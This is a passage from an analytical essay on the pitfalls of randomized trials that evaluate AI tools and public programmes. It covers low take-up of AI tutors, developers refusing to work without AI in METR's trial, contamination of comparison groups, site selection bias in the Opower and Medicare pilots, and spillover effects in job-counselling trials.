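In Sierra Leone, pupils had little say in whether they used the tutor. Teachers set the topic, put pupils in pairs at a shared device and led a discussion afterwards, in two lessons a week for eight weeks. A pupil who fell short of 12 hours had probably missed lessons or had a teacher who held fewer of them. Low take-up here therefore reflects attendance and organisation more than anyone's opinion of AI.

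Google scaled up the offer effect in two ways. The first used random assignment to estimate that completing at least 12 hours had an effect of 0.38 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.72). The second estimated an effect of 0.016 standard deviations per hour, so 12 hours would have an effect of about 0.19. This is half the first estimate, although both come from the same trial and the same offer effect.

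The explanation lies in the first assumption. The 12-hour version counts a pupil with 11 hours as a non-user and credits whatever that pupil learned to classmates who passed the threshold, which pushes the estimate up. Those classmates also often did far more than 12 hours, since classrooms with the tutor averaged about 15. The per-hour version avoids the threshold but assumes the twentieth hour helps as much as the first. A ministry planning 12 hours of lessons would be unwise to rely on 0.38.

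The offer in Sierra Leone also included more than access to a chatbot. Classrooms with the tutor had tablets or computers and a set lesson structure, and each school had a field monitor who charged the devices and dealt with technical problems. Google trained the teachers of both groups before the lottery, so the training cannot explain the difference, but the rest of the package could. Google itself attributes the result to an integrated approach in which teachers were essential.

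In Tennessee, schools required pupils to practise but not to talk to the tutor. Pupils with the program practised for about 30 minutes a week on Khan Academy. The median pupil messaged Khanmigo in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake, and about one message in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. When practice is voluntary too, pupils can end up barely using a program. In a study mentioned by LA School Report, pupils used an AI tutoring program for an average of about two minutes a week in one district and five in another, although they were expected to do two 30-minute sessions.

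Oreopoulos and Low estimate that, in the second year of the trial, the effect of a full year in the sessions was 0.14 standard deviations, while the offer effect was 0.08. Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, writes in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy* that he wants "to anchor on" 0.14. The figure is legitimate but narrow, because "participation" here means that a pupil was still attending the remedial sessions, and pupils left them once their scores improved. The estimate relies on the assumption that pupils who had left gained nothing more from having attended. Oreopoulos and Low note that if some of the benefit lasted, 0.14 is an upper limit on the effect on participants. A district that buys the program for every pupil who enters the sessions should expect a result closer to the offer effect.

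The researchers kept pupils who left remedial sessions in their analysis because, if the program works, some pupils will respond to it and leave. Analyzing only the pupils who remained would compare the program's least successful pupils with an unfiltered comparison group. When they tried this, the remaining pupils with the program had noticeably lower starting scores than the remaining pupils without it, though the two full groups had been well matched.

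Neither figure isolates the effect of talking to the AI tutor, because being in a chosen year group changed how long pupils practised, what they practised and whether they had a tutor. Dividing the offer effect by the number of conversations gives 0.04 standard deviations for each weekly chat, but the researchers think this is the effect of the practice. The gains also resemble those that other studies have found for Khan Academy without AI. The trial provides good evidence for structured practice but little about how Khanmigo would affect a pupil who used it properly.

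The Maryland trial is the hardest to interpret. According to Barshay, the university's provost (its chief academic officer) asked for the study before releasing the chatbot to all 40,000 students. The university sought volunteer instructors through a public call, *Participants Sought for Campus Study of AI Classroom Support*. Students in the chosen courses received links and guidance, and instructors received talking points and a weekly email on usage, but nobody had to use the chatbot. The effect of offering the chatbot is the right quantity for deciding whether to release it to everybody, and the estimate is that access lowered final marks.

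Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, argues that the result is not credible because so few students used the chatbot. The arithmetic supports him. If access lowered marks by 0.29 standard deviations and only 15% of students used the tool, dividing the first figure by the second gives a loss of about 1.9 standard deviations per user. That would take a student from the middle of the class into the bottom 3%. About 40% of these users had only one session, which could hardly lower their marks that much.

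So either access lowered marks by some route other than use, or the estimate is wrong. Liu and colleagues point to the wider AI environment at the university. For example, a chatbot on the official course page might have made students feel freer to rely on ChatGPT, though data on use of the university's own tool cannot confirm this. Chance is at least as likely an explanation. With 15 instructors in each group, a few strict markers or weak teachers in one group could shift the average, even though the researchers randomly assigned instructors within sets of the same or similar courses. The overall estimate of −0.29 is also not statistically significant by the usual standard. Given these results, the university should hesitate to promise better marks, but the trial is weak evidence that the chatbot harms students who use it.

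### Refusing to go without AI

In the tutor trials, many people ignored an AI tool that was available to them. In trials among programmers, by contrast, participants have not wanted to be in the comparison group. METR (2026) reports on a trial that began in August 2025 with 57 experienced open-source developers, ten of whom had taken part in its earlier trial. The developers submitted more than 800 tasks from their own projects, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid the use of AI.

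When AI was allowed, tasks took an estimated 18% less time for the ten returning developers (95% confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the 47 new developers (15% less to 9% more). The earlier trial had found that AI made tasks take 19% longer, so the new figures suggest an improvement. But both intervals include zero, and METR regards the data as very weak evidence about the size of the change.

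Developers increasingly avoided working without AI, which affected both who joined METR's trial and which tasks they submitted. Some declined to join because they would have had to do half of their tasks without AI. Among those who joined, 30% to 50% told METR that they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer described avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

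A made-up example shows how much holding back tasks could change a trial's result. A developer has eight tasks that take 5 hours each without AI and 4.75 with it, and two that take 20 hours each without AI and 2 with it. If the developer submits all ten, AI cuts the total time by nearly half, from 80 hours to 42. If the developer holds back the two long ones, the trial finds a saving of only 5%. This kind of selection is why METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on the benefit.

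The argument depends on developers being able to tell which tasks AI will shorten. If they guess badly, the tasks they hold back will resemble the ones they submit, and the bias will be small. They may well guess badly, since METR's earlier trial showed that developers' estimates of the time they save can be quite unreliable. The blogger TFD (2026) tested this with METR's published data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*. Before randomization, developers had estimated how long each task would take with and without AI. AI cut the time by 12% on tasks where they expected it to save at least an hour, and by 5% on the others. Their guesses therefore seem somewhat informative, although TFD gives no margins of error and picked the one-hour cut-off partly because it produced a large difference.

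TFD also made a rough correction for the missing tasks and developers. If half are missing and these resemble the most favourable ones in the data, the time saving is about 20%, compared with 6% in the uncorrected data. TFD presents the 20% figure as an illustration that deliberately leans high, but it is not an upper bound, because the tasks that developers held back may be unlike any they submitted.

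METR is probably right about the direction of the bias, but "lower bound" is a little strong. The central estimates are probably too low, but the data are compatible with AI having slowed these developers slightly on the tasks they submitted. Among the trial's other problems, some developers ran several AI agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, so they found it hard to report how long each task took.

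Some developers also failed to finish tasks after learning that they could not use AI, and one finished none of them. METR considers this less serious than the other kinds of refusal, and it may have been rarer. But while holding a task back before the draw keeps the comparison fair for the tasks that are left, abandoning one after the draw means the two sets of finished tasks are no longer alike. If people give up on the tasks that are most tedious without AI, the finished tasks done without AI look quicker than they should, which again shrinks the measured benefit of AI.

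METR cut pay from $150 an hour in the first trial to $50 in the second, and some of the developers who refused at $50 might well have accepted at $150. Based on its interviews and surveys, METR believes that higher expectations of AI explain most of the refusals, but nobody can separate the two causes with confidence because the pay cut came at the same time.

Of the six ways forward METR lists, the most promising is a shorter, more intensive trial with higher pay, since developers will more readily agree to a few days without AI than to months. METR could learn still more by offering different rates of pay at random. If the estimated benefit of AI rose as higher pay drew in more reluctant developers, that would indicate how much their refusals had lowered the estimate.

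Another proposal is to give every developer a fixed task. This stops people from holding tasks back and would make the quality of the work easier to compare. But it is less realistic than METR's design, which studied people on projects they knew well. Researchers could perhaps keep some of that realism by drawing tasks at random from each project's existing list of open issues, instead of letting the developer choose. Developers could still refuse to take part.

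METR also suggests randomizing by developer rather than by task, so that each developer uses AI for everything or for nothing. This reduces the incentive to hold back particular tasks, but METR acknowledges that it would make recruitment harder and the estimates less precise. People who dislike doing half of their work without AI will dislike doing all of it that way even more. Developers assigned to work without AI might also leave the trial, and the two groups would then no longer be comparable.

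The other three proposals avoid refusal by giving up the randomised comparison. Records of developers' AI use show how common it is, but they bring back self-selection. Better questionnaires still rely on people's guesses about how long the work would have taken without AI. Tests of what AI agents can do on their own do not measure the effect on the people who work with them. These sources may become more important if refusal keeps growing, and they will be easier to interpret if METR can still run a small, well-paid trial to check them against.

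### When the comparison group uses AI too

Contamination occurs when members of the comparison group use the system being tested, or one like it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists it among the threats specific to AI trials, because people can easily use a model that the researchers have not sanctioned. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run such trials and found the same concern. As AI tools become part of ordinary work, it gets harder to define a comparison group and to prevent contamination.

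The complier ratio corrects for contamination from the 5% of caseworkers in the comparison group who used the drafting tool, since it subtracts them from the 40%. It does not correct for people who used a different tool. Suppose the drafting tool adds 2 cases a week compared with no AI, and a free chatbot adds 1.5. If 60% of the compliers would have used the chatbot without the offer, the average gain from the offer across all compliers is 2 minus 0.9, or 1.1 cases. The offer effect then falls from 0.7 to about 0.4.

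The trial correctly estimates what the office gains by buying the tool when its staff already have chatbots, which is the figure a manager needs when deciding whether to buy it. But a regulator would be mistaken to read 1.1 as the benefit of AI to caseworkers. A ban on all AI in the office would also take away the chatbots, so the loss would be larger than 1.1.

Counting the use of any AI tool in the denominator of the ratio is a poor way to estimate the effect of AI as such if the offer also leads people to swap one tool for another. Somebody who moves from the chatbot to the drafting tool uses AI either way, so the swap doesn't change the rate of use, but it may change the result. If it does, the offer affects results other than through measured use, and the first assumption fails again.

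Comparison groups can vary widely, as the tutor trials show. In Tennessee, 14 of the 18 schools used maths software in the comparison sessions, so the trial measured Khan Academy with Khanmigo against a mixture of teaching and rival programs. In Maryland, the comparison students could use ChatGPT freely, so as a test of AI in general, that trial was close to an encouragement design.

The Sierra Leone trial kept its two groups of classrooms the most strictly separate. Field monitors watched for use of Gemini in the comparison classrooms and recorded only two incidents, in both cases a pupil sitting in on part of a lesson. But many teachers taught both kinds of classroom, and in focus groups 13 teachers described preparing lessons with Gemini, one of them almost every day. The trial required some of this preparation for the Gemini lessons. If the rest improved teaching in the comparison classrooms,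 those pupils benefited a little from the AI, and the trial understates its effect.

Contamination also changes over time. If the free chatbots improve, the measured benefit of the drafting tool will fall from one year's trial to the next, even if the tool stays the same. Results from different years are therefore comparable only if each trial records which AI tools the comparison group had and how much they used them. A survey can easily ask about this, but staff who are breaking a rule may not answer honestly, and office network logs would record only part of what they do on their own phones.

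Forbidding all AI in the comparison group would give a cleaner contrast, but it recreates METR's problem, because the people who value AI most will refuse to join or will quietly break the rule. For most decisions about a particular product, it is better to let the comparison group work as it normally would. A strict ban makes sense when the question is how AI compares with no AI, and the trial should then be short and well paid.

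## Places and organisations that volunteer for pilots

Even if a trial assigns people at random and keeps its comparison group well away from the AI system, its result can mislead a regulator, because hospitals, councils and companies have their own reasons for agreeing or refusing to host it.

Site selection bias arises when places that host a pilot respond differently from places that do not. It is harder to measure than self-selection by individuals, because researchers need sound results for the same programme at many sites, including some that joined late or reluctantly. The most informative cases come from older programmes unrelated to AI.

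### An energy-saving letter in 111 trials

The American company Opower posts a two-page letter, the Home Energy Report, to households on behalf of their electricity utilities. The letter compares each household's electricity use with its neighbours' and suggests ways to use less. Opower ran almost every programme as a randomised trial, because it is easy to leave a randomly chosen group of households off a mailing list. *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015) brings together 111 of these trials, covering 8.6 million households at 58 utilities.

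Allcott's forecasts from the first ten trials overestimated the letter's average effect in the next 101, even though the early trials involved about 508,000 households in different parts of the country and Allcott had detailed records on them. The letter cut electricity use by about 1.7% on average in the first ten trials and 1.26% in the later ones. Allcott forecast the later average in two standard ways, which gave estimates that were 0.41 and 0.66 percentage points too high. If every large utility in the country had adopted the letter, errors of that size would have overstated the first year's savings by $560 million to $920 million.

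Homes with electric heating saved more than others and were three times as common at the later sites (36% against 12%). One method therefore raised the forecast, a reasonable adjustment that increased the error. The other method, which gave more weight to early households that resembled the later ones, barely changed the forecast. At individual sites, the predicted and actual effects were uncorrelated.

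The gap came from utilities' choices about whether and when to join, and which customers to start with. Households' own choices cannot explain it, because the utilities sent the letters without asking and only about 0.6% of recipients cancelled them in the first year. Many utilities began with the customers who used the most electricity, and so could save more, before extending the letter to lighter users. Utilities in richer areas with stronger environmental views were more likely to sign up, and customers there responded more. For-profit utilities mostly waited until other utilities had shown that the letter worked and conservation rules had tightened. The letter had less effect at these utilities, perhaps because their customers gave less attention to mail from the company.

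Only the choice of heavy users involved deliberately picking people who would respond well. The managers of a utility in a wealthy, environmentally minded town may not have known that their customers were unusual. Allcott also points out that starting with the most responsive people is often a sensible use of money. But it is a mistake to use their results to forecast how everyone else will respond.

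### Why more trials did not cure the bias

Researchers usually repeat a trial elsewhere to find out whether the first result was a peculiarity of one place. This works if the peculiarities of different places cancel out. Write $\tau_s$ for the average effect at site $s$, and $D_s=1$ if the site is among those with a trial. The average over trial sites is a fair forecast for the others only if

$$E[\tau_s \mid D_s=1]=E[\tau_s \mid D_s=0]$$

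This condition allows effects to differ between sites, as they did for the letter, whose savings ranged from 0.5% to 2.63%. It requires only that trial sites are not systematically better or worse than the rest, which choosing sites at random would ensure on average. Running more trials at sites that volunteer makes the left side of the equation more precise but does not bring it closer to the right side.

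In Allcott's data, the standard deviation of the effect across the 111 sites was 0.45 percentage points, so ten sites drawn at random would typically miss the overall average by about 0.14 points (0.45 divided by the square root of ten). But the average effect at the first ten sites was about 0.4 points larger than at the later sites. Ten more trials at the same sort of utility would have cut the chance error to about 0.10 points but would not have reduced the rest of the gap.

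Even 111 trials may be too few for an unbiased national forecast. The utilities that had signed up by 2013 still served richer and more environmentally minded areas than the average American utility, which suggests that the letter would do less elsewhere. They were also more often for-profit companies, which suggests that it would do more elsewhere. Allcott concludes that the sites were still more favourable than average on balance, and finds signs that they also differed in unrecorded ways.

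Randomised trials are still worth running. Allcott also estimated the letter's effect without the randomised comparison groups, by comparing households' electricity use before and after the letters began and by using trends at other utilities in the same state. Trial results from other sites predicted the effect at a given site more accurately than these estimates from the site itself.

Site selection also matters in medicine, a closer parallel for many AI systems. Allcott compared 4,653 American hospitals and found that the 1,722 that had hosted at least one drug trial were larger, more urban and better equipped. They also had lower death rates among patients with heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia. They did worse on some other measures, such as infections and other conditions acquired in hospital, possibly because they treat more difficult cases.

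These differences can affect patients when a treatment spreads. In the 1990s, two large trials tested an operation to clear the carotid artery in the neck. Only experienced hospitals and surgeons with low death rates could take part. The trials found the operation fairly effective, and its use nearly doubled. Allcott cites later research that found significantly higher death rates at hospitals outside the trials, where drugs might have been the better choice for some patients.

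### Pilots that officials want to succeed

Opower's letter was almost the same everywhere, so a utility could do little to make its trial go well. Most public programmes depend much more on the effort of the people running them. China has the largest record of such pilots because its central government has routinely tested policies in selected places before deciding whether to adopt them nationally.

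*Policy Experimentation in China* (Wang and Yang, 2021) traces 633 policy experiments between 1980 and 2020 using 19,812 government documents. Ministries usually assigned the sites, though they sometimes asked for willing local governments, and provinces often passed the task to particular cities or counties. But local officials' ambitions influenced who took part, so these experiments are also relevant to volunteering.

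More than 80% of the experiments took place in areas that were economically better off than those left out, although the national planning commission calls for representative sites. Wang and Yang attribute nearly half of this skew towards better-off areas to officials' incentives. Local politicians' promotion prospects influenced whether their areas took part, and political ties influenced which places ministers chose.

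Local governments also made more effort while the central government was watching. During an experiment, they spent almost 5% more on the policy area under trial, and politicians with stronger hopes of promotion accounted for much of this increase. Local governments did not repeat the extra spending when the policy went national. Even a perfectly representative set of sites would not have solved this problem, because the pilot tested the policy together with extra effort that was missing from the national rollout.

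A well-informed central government could have corrected for both distortions. To test whether it did, Wang and Yang looked at events that improved local results without making a policy any better, such as an unexpected rise in a local government's income from land during the experiment. Policies whose test sites benefited from such events were significantly more likely to become national policy, which is good evidence that the central government was not fully correcting for local conditions.

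Experiments in better-off places were also more likely to lead to national policies. This is weaker evidence of a mistake, because ministries may have sent their most promising ideas to places they trusted. The results after policies went national are easier to interpret, with areas that resembled a policy's test sites benefiting substantially more than areas that did not. The published version, Wang and Yang (2025), keeps the findings on favourable sites, extra effort and incomplete correction.

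Not every set of pilots is badly skewed. Wang and Yang cite other research that found only limited site selection bias in trials of microcredit and of cash payments to poor families, and little favourable selection among the American states that adopt new policies first. Selection can also make a programme look less effective than it would be elsewhere. An organisation that likes trying new things may already run several good programmes with the same aim, so a new one adds less there.

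### A Medicare reform that became voluntary halfway through

The energy trials and the Chinese experiments show that places that host pilots differ from other places, but they give little evidence of how the places that refuse would have responded. An American reform provides that evidence, because the government first required hospitals to take part and then let some leave.

Medicare, the public health insurance programme for elderly and disabled Americans, traditionally pays separately for each service. For a hip replacement, it might pay the hospital, the surgeon and the nursing facility where the patient recovers. Under the reform, Medicare set a single price for an episode of care, from the hospital stay until 90 days after discharge. If the bills came to less than that price, the hospital received the difference. If they came to more, the hospital might have to pay Medicare. The aim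 was to give hospitals a reason to avoid unnecessary care.

Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary Regulation*, studied both stages of the reform. Medicare randomly assigned metropolitan areas, and after some exclusions 67 were under the new system and 104 comparison areas were under the old one. From April 2016, every eligible hospital in the 67 areas had to take part. The average bill per episode fell by about $800, or 3%, mainly because hospitals sent fewer patients to nursing facilities. Einav and colleagues found no clear change in complications, emergency visits or readmissions. Medicare's spending did not fall, because it had set the prices close to what it would have paid anyway.

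Mandatory participation was controversial from the start, and 179 members of Congress signed a letter of protest. In December 2017, Medicare made participation voluntary in the 33 of the 67 areas with the lowest past spending, and 73 of the 279 hospitals there chose to stay. All 279 had already spent nearly two years under the new system, so Einav and colleagues could compare how the hospitals that stayed and those that left had responded to it while it was mandatory.

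### Selection on levels and on slopes

A hospital could have two quite different reasons to stay. Write $b$ for the price Medicare offers it per episode, $\lambda$ for its average bill under the old system, and $\omega$ for the amount by which it would cut that bill under the new one. In Einav and colleagues' model, staying is profitable if

$$(b-\lambda)+\frac{\omega}{2}>0$$

The term $b-\lambda$ is what the hospital gains per episode if it changes nothing. If its bills average $23,000 and the price is $24,000, it gains $1,000. Joining for this reason is called selection on levels.

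The term $\omega/2$ is the hospital's gain from changing its behaviour. It is half of the saving because, in the model, the effort of achieving the saving offsets the other half. A hospital that joins because its $\omega$ is large is selecting on slopes.

A hospital that joins because of how much it can improve (its slope) reduces the cost of its patients' care, whereas taxpayers get nothing for the money they pay a hospital that joins because of how it was already doing (its level). A voluntary scheme is therefore attractive if hospitals differ mainly in slope, and wasteful if they differ mainly in level.

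Hospitals that could choose whether to participate differed mainly in what their bills would have been without the reform. Einav and colleagues estimate that these bills would have averaged about $25,000 an episode, with a standard deviation between hospitals of nearly $5,000, and that the reform reduced them by about $250. This reduction is smaller than the trial's $800 partly because it covers only the areas with low past spending, and partly because the model gives smaller estimates than the simple comparison. Medicare partly adjusted its prices for each hospital's past bills, which offset roughly half of the differences between hospitals. The remaining variation was still about ten times the average reduction.

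The hospitals' choices fit this picture. Before the reform, the average bill at hospitals that later stayed was about $1,600 lower than at hospitals that left. While participation was mandatory, the stayers reduced their bills by $791 and the leavers by $665, a difference that could easily be chance. Evidence of selection on slopes, meaning selection on the size of the reform's effect, was somewhat better in payments for nursing facilities and similar care, which stayers cut by $518 and leavers by $176.

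An evaluator who saw only the voluntary years and compared hospitals in the scheme with those outside it would have credited the reform with a gap of about $1,600 that existed before it began. Many earlier studies of similar voluntary schemes reported large savings, but Einav and colleagues note that selection is hard to separate from the scheme's effect in such studies.

The voluntary scheme was still a modest improvement on the old system. Einav and colleagues simulated three versions for the hospitals that had a choice. Their measure of net benefit adds up the gains to hospitals and taxpayers and assumes that patients fare equally well. It counts each dollar of public spending as $1.15 because raising taxes has costs.

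| Per episode | Old system | Voluntary scheme | Compulsory scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of episodes under the new system | 0% | 39% | 100% |
| Medicare spending | $25,517 | $25,055 | $23,659 |
| Net benefit compared with the old system | – | $127 | $402 |

The compulsory scheme's lead is less secure than it looks. About two-thirds of its net benefit comes from paying hospitals less, because by this stage the prices were nearly $2,000 below their average bills. Only a third comes from better incentives. The result also depends on why hospitals left, which prices and savings do not fully explain. If the remaining reason was habit, the table's ranking holds. If changing how they worked had real costs that the researchers could not observe, the voluntary scheme does better, because it let the hospitals with the highest costs avoid them.

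Medicare could also reduce selection on levels by setting prices closer to each hospital's past spending. In the simulations, a voluntary scheme with one price for all hospitals produced a net benefit of $91 per episode, and the best prices Medicare could realistically set produced $150. The benefit from Medicare's actual prices fell between the two. But personalised prices pay efficient hospitals less than wasteful ones, which may seem unfair, and a hospital that expects this year's savings to lower next year's price has less reason to save.

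### The record of Medicare's innovation center

The hip and knee reform was one of dozens of pilots run by the Center for Medicare and Medicaid Innovation, which Congress created in 2010 to find ways to cut costs or improve care. Nearly all of the center's pilots have been voluntary, so its record gives some idea of what happens when a public body relies on volunteers for years.

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of federal programmes for Congress, found that the center increased net federal spending by $5.4 billion between 2011 and 2020 (CBO 2023). The center spent $7.9 billion on running its pilots, which saved $2.6 billion on care. The method CBO used when the center was created would have predicted a net saving of $2.8 billion over the same period. Six of the 49 pilots with published evaluations produced statistically significant savings.

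CBO gives voluntary participation as one reason for the shortfall. Hospitals and doctors can choose to join only the pilots they expect to profit from and leave those that lose them money, and the center may have to offer better terms to keep them. But CBO also found that the center was slower than expected to identify pilots worth expanding, and that overlapping pilots gave the same providers conflicting incentives, so the $5.4 billion is not an estimate of the cost of self-selection.

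The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, counted 70 pilots up to January 2025 in *CMS Innovation Center* (2026), of which the government had expanded four. Participation was voluntary in 22 of the 24 pilots still running. In the 18 finished pilots of health care providers with final evaluations, between 0% and 78% of participants dropped out. Those that left often blamed actual or expected financial losses, and several evaluations noted that they tended to be smaller organisations.

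A pilot looks more successful than it was if the organisations that did badly have dropped out. An evaluator can avoid this by analysing everyone who enrolled, including those who dropped out, as Oreopoulos and Low did with their pupils. In a pilot with organisations, though, that requires data from organisations that no longer want to cooperate.

Three of the four expanded pilots were voluntary, so results from volunteers can lead the government to expand a programme. One of the three, a coaching programme for people at high risk of diabetes, saved an estimated $2,650 per person in its first 15 months, and the government approved it for wider use. According to CBO, however, the expanded version has produced no evidence of savings, and by 2021 only 4,848 people had taken part. The change could reflect different participants, different providers or weaker delivery, and the published results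 do not separate these explanations.

Officials told GAO that voluntary pilots still make sense for untested ideas, but that it is hard to predict from them how much a compulsory version would save. The center is now moving towards compulsory schemes. In August 2026, Medicare finalised one for joint replacement payments, which will start nationwide in January 2028 (Dyrda, 2026, *CMS finalizes CJR-X*). Hospitals objected to being forced to join (Halleman, 2026, *Medicare finalizes 2.3% hospital inpatient pay raise for 2027*). A nationwide requirement stops hospitals from choosing whether to take part, but leaves few under the old system to compare with.

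### Both kinds of selection in an AI pilot

Suppose a health ministry offers 100 hospitals of equal size an AI system that moves urgent scans to the top of the radiologists' queue. The ministry measures the percentage of urgent scans that a radiologist reports on within an hour, and pays a bonus to any participating hospital that exceeds 70%. All the figures below are invented.

| Type of hospital | Number | Without AI | With AI | Joins the pilot? |
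|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already fast | 20 | 85% | 86% | Yes, for the bonus |
| Slow, with good digital records | 20 | 60% | 75% | Yes, to improve |
| Slow, with poor digital records | 60 | 60% | 62% | No |

The 40 participating hospitals average 80.5% with the system, and the 60 others average 60% without it. A ministry comparing the two groups would see a gap of 20.5 points. But the participants would have averaged 72.5% without the system, so its average effect on them is 8 points. The other 12.5 points come from the fast hospitals' head start, which is selection on levels.

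The ministry could measure the 8-point gain by randomising among the 40 volunteers, for example by giving half of them the system a year before the rest. It might also get close by comparing each hospital with its own past results, if nothing else changed in the meantime. Neither method would measure the effect of extending the system to the other 60 hospitals, where the gain is only 2 points. The gap comes from selection on slopes, as many of the volunteers joined because they had more to gain.

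Changing the bonus affects the two kinds of selection differently. Suppose the ministry follows the logic of personalised prices and rewards only hospitals that improve on their own record by at least 5 points. The fast hospitals then have no reason to join, so the ministry stops paying for results it would have had anyway. But the pilot now consists only of the 20 hospitals that gain 15 points, so its measured effect is further than before from the 2 points that the remaining slow hospitals would gain.

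A pilot can also understate an AI system's value. If only the fast hospitals had the time and staff to take part, the ministry would measure a gain of 1 point and might drop a system that would help 20 other hospitals a great deal. This could happen with AI because the institutions that volunteer first may be those with the best staff and equipment, which have the least room to improve.

The Chinese experience suggests that the ministry should also check how much of the gain depends on extra help. The system's supplier has a strong incentive to send engineers to the pilot hospitals, and managers who championed the pilot may give radiologists extra time to learn the system. If this help accounts for 5 of the 15 points gained at the slow but well-prepared hospitals, those hospitals will gain only 10 once it ends. The ministry should record who provided the help and what it cost, and then either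 budget for it everywhere or run part of the pilot without it.

A firm may apply to test a product in a regulatory sandbox, a scheme run under a regulator's supervision, because the product already meets the standard, because the regulator's advice will improve it, or both. A high pass rate among applicants does not show which of these reasons applies.

Unlike most evaluators, the ministry probably already receives waiting times from all 100 hospitals. These records would show that the hospitals that declined were slower than the average volunteer, but not how much the AI system would help them. To find that out, the ministry needs to get some of them to use it, by paying them, lending them staff or requiring them to take part. If it expands the system in waves instead, it should measure the effect again in each wave. A decline from wave to wave, like the one in Allcott's data, would suggest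 that the hospitals yet to join will gain even less.

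## Spillovers to people outside the treated group

The ministry's hypothetical AI system puts urgent scans first, so other patients wait longer unless the radiologists also work faster. This delay is a spillover, an effect of the system on people not assigned to it. The ministry will miss the delay if it measures only urgent scans. Even when a scheme is voluntary, the people affected by a spillover have usually had no say in whether the scheme went ahead.

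### The assumption that spillovers break

A comparison group is a fair stand-in for the treated group only if one person's outcome does not depend on whether other people receive the system. Statisticians call this the no-interference assumption. Randomisation does not guarantee it, because people in the two groups may still work together, compete or infect one another.

*Potential pilot problems* (Boehmer, Jones and Zhang, 2020) illustrates this with trials of deworming drugs in Kenya. People who take the drug are less likely to infect others in their village, so their untreated neighbours benefit too. Comparing treated and untreated people within a village therefore understates the drug's benefit.

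The effect on treated people has two parts. Write $Y(1,p)$ for the average result of people who are offered a system when a share $p$ of their area is offered it, and $Y(0,p)$ for the average result of the people in that area without an offer. Then

$$Y(1,p)-Y(0,0)=\big[Y(1,p)-Y(0,p)\big]+\big[Y(0,p)-Y(0,0)\big]$$

The left side compares the outcomes of people who have the offer with the outcomes they would have had if nobody had it. The first bracket is the direct effect, which an ordinary trial measures. The second is the spillover on people without the offer, which is assumed to be zero in an ordinary trial.

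### Four kinds of spillover

People in the comparison group may learn from colleagues who use the AI. For example, a caseworker without the AI drafting tool might copy the clearer letters that a colleague writes with it. If the caseworker used the tool directly, that would be contamination. Learning from colleagues usually improves the comparison group's results, so the trial understates the benefit.

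Users may also compete with other people for a fixed number of places, such as jobs, university places or slots in a radiologist's day. Some of what users gain is then taken from other people, so the trial overstates the overall benefit.

An AI tool can shift work onto others. A programmer who writes code faster with AI sends more of it to colleagues, who have to check it. A trial that records only the programmer's time misses the extra hours colleagues spend checking, so it overstates the time saved. If those colleagues are in the comparison group, the extra checking also slows their own work, which inflates the estimated benefit further.

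Finally, bystanders may be at risk. A driverless car can hit a pedestrian who is in neither group of a trial. The trial could measure the effect on passengers accurately and still miss this harm. Changing who gets the cars would not fix that, so the evaluators have to decide in advance to record what happens to other road users.

### Competition for a fixed number of jobs

Suppose 200 people apply for 100 jobs, and a random half of them get an AI tool that improves their applications. Employers hire 60 of the 100 applicants with the tool and 40 of the 100 without it. The measured benefit is 20 percentage points. But employers would have filled the same 100 jobs if nobody had the tool, and each applicant would have had a 50% chance.

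The direct effect of 20 points combines a 10-point gain for applicants with the tool and a 10-point loss for applicants without it. If all 200 applicants had the tool, each would again have a 50% chance, and the tool would still cost money.

The 20 points are still the right figure for one applicant deciding whether to use the tool when half of the others do. Each applicant has a good reason to use it, even though applicants as a group gain nothing. High voluntary take-up is therefore poor evidence that a tool of this kind benefits its users.

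A small pilot makes the loss harder to see. If only 10 of 200 applicants have the tool and they win 2 extra jobs between them, the other 190 get 2 fewer jobs. The net gain is still zero, but the hiring rate among those 190 falls by only about 1 percentage point, which a trial of this size could not detect.

The example depends on the number of jobs being fixed. A tool that helped employers find suitable people might lead them to fill vacancies that would otherwise have stayed open, which would raise total hiring. Evaluators need a design that distinguishes new jobs from transferred ones.

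### Randomising in two stages

The usual remedy is to randomise twice. Evaluators first randomly set the share of people in each area who will receive the offer, with some areas set to zero. They then randomly choose who receives it within each area. The table shows what they would see in the hiring example if each city had 200 applicants and 100 jobs.

| Share of applicants offered the tool | Hired, with the tool | Hired, without it | Hired overall |
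|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 50% | 50% |
| 50% | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| 100% | 50% | – | 50% |

Comparing applicants with and without the tool in the 50% city gives the direct effect. Comparing applicants without the tool in the 50% city with those in the 0% city gives the spillover, a loss of 10 points. If the tool added jobs, overall hiring (the last column) would rise with the share of applicants who had it. A real trial would need many cities at each share, because cities differ for reasons unrelated to the tool.

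### Job counselling in France

Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012), in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, used this design to evaluate a French government programme. From 2007, the labour ministry paid private agencies to give intensive counselling to young graduates who had been without stable work for at least six months. An agency could earn up to €2,100 per person, and part of the fee depended on whether the person found and kept a job.

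The researchers sorted 235 areas into 47 sets of five similar areas. Within each set, they randomly assigned one area to each of five levels, offering counselling to none, 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the eligible job seekers. They then randomly chose who received the offer within each area. Nearly 30,000 people took part. Those without an offer could still use the ordinary public employment service.

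J-PAL, the research network the team belongs to, reports that after eight months people with the offer were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a long-term job than people without it in the same areas. But the people without it were 2.1 points less likely to have one than job seekers in areas with no programme. The offer therefore left its recipients only 0.4 points better off than if there had been no programme, and this difference was not statistically significant. In the most competitive job markets, people without the offer did 7.7 points worse than job seekers in areas with no programme. By twelve months, the gain over people without the offer in the same areas had disappeared too.

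Take-up helps to explain the 0.4, because only 35% of people with the offer enrolled. If nobody else enrolled, and if competition hurt everyone in a treated area equally, as Crépon and colleagues assume, then those who enrolled gained about 7 points directly (2.5 divided by 0.35), or 5 points after subtracting the 2.1 they lost to competition. The 65% who did not enrol lost the same 2.1 points with no gain to offset it. The complier effect of 7 points is correct as a comparison with people in the same area, but it overstates how much the programme helped those who enrolled.

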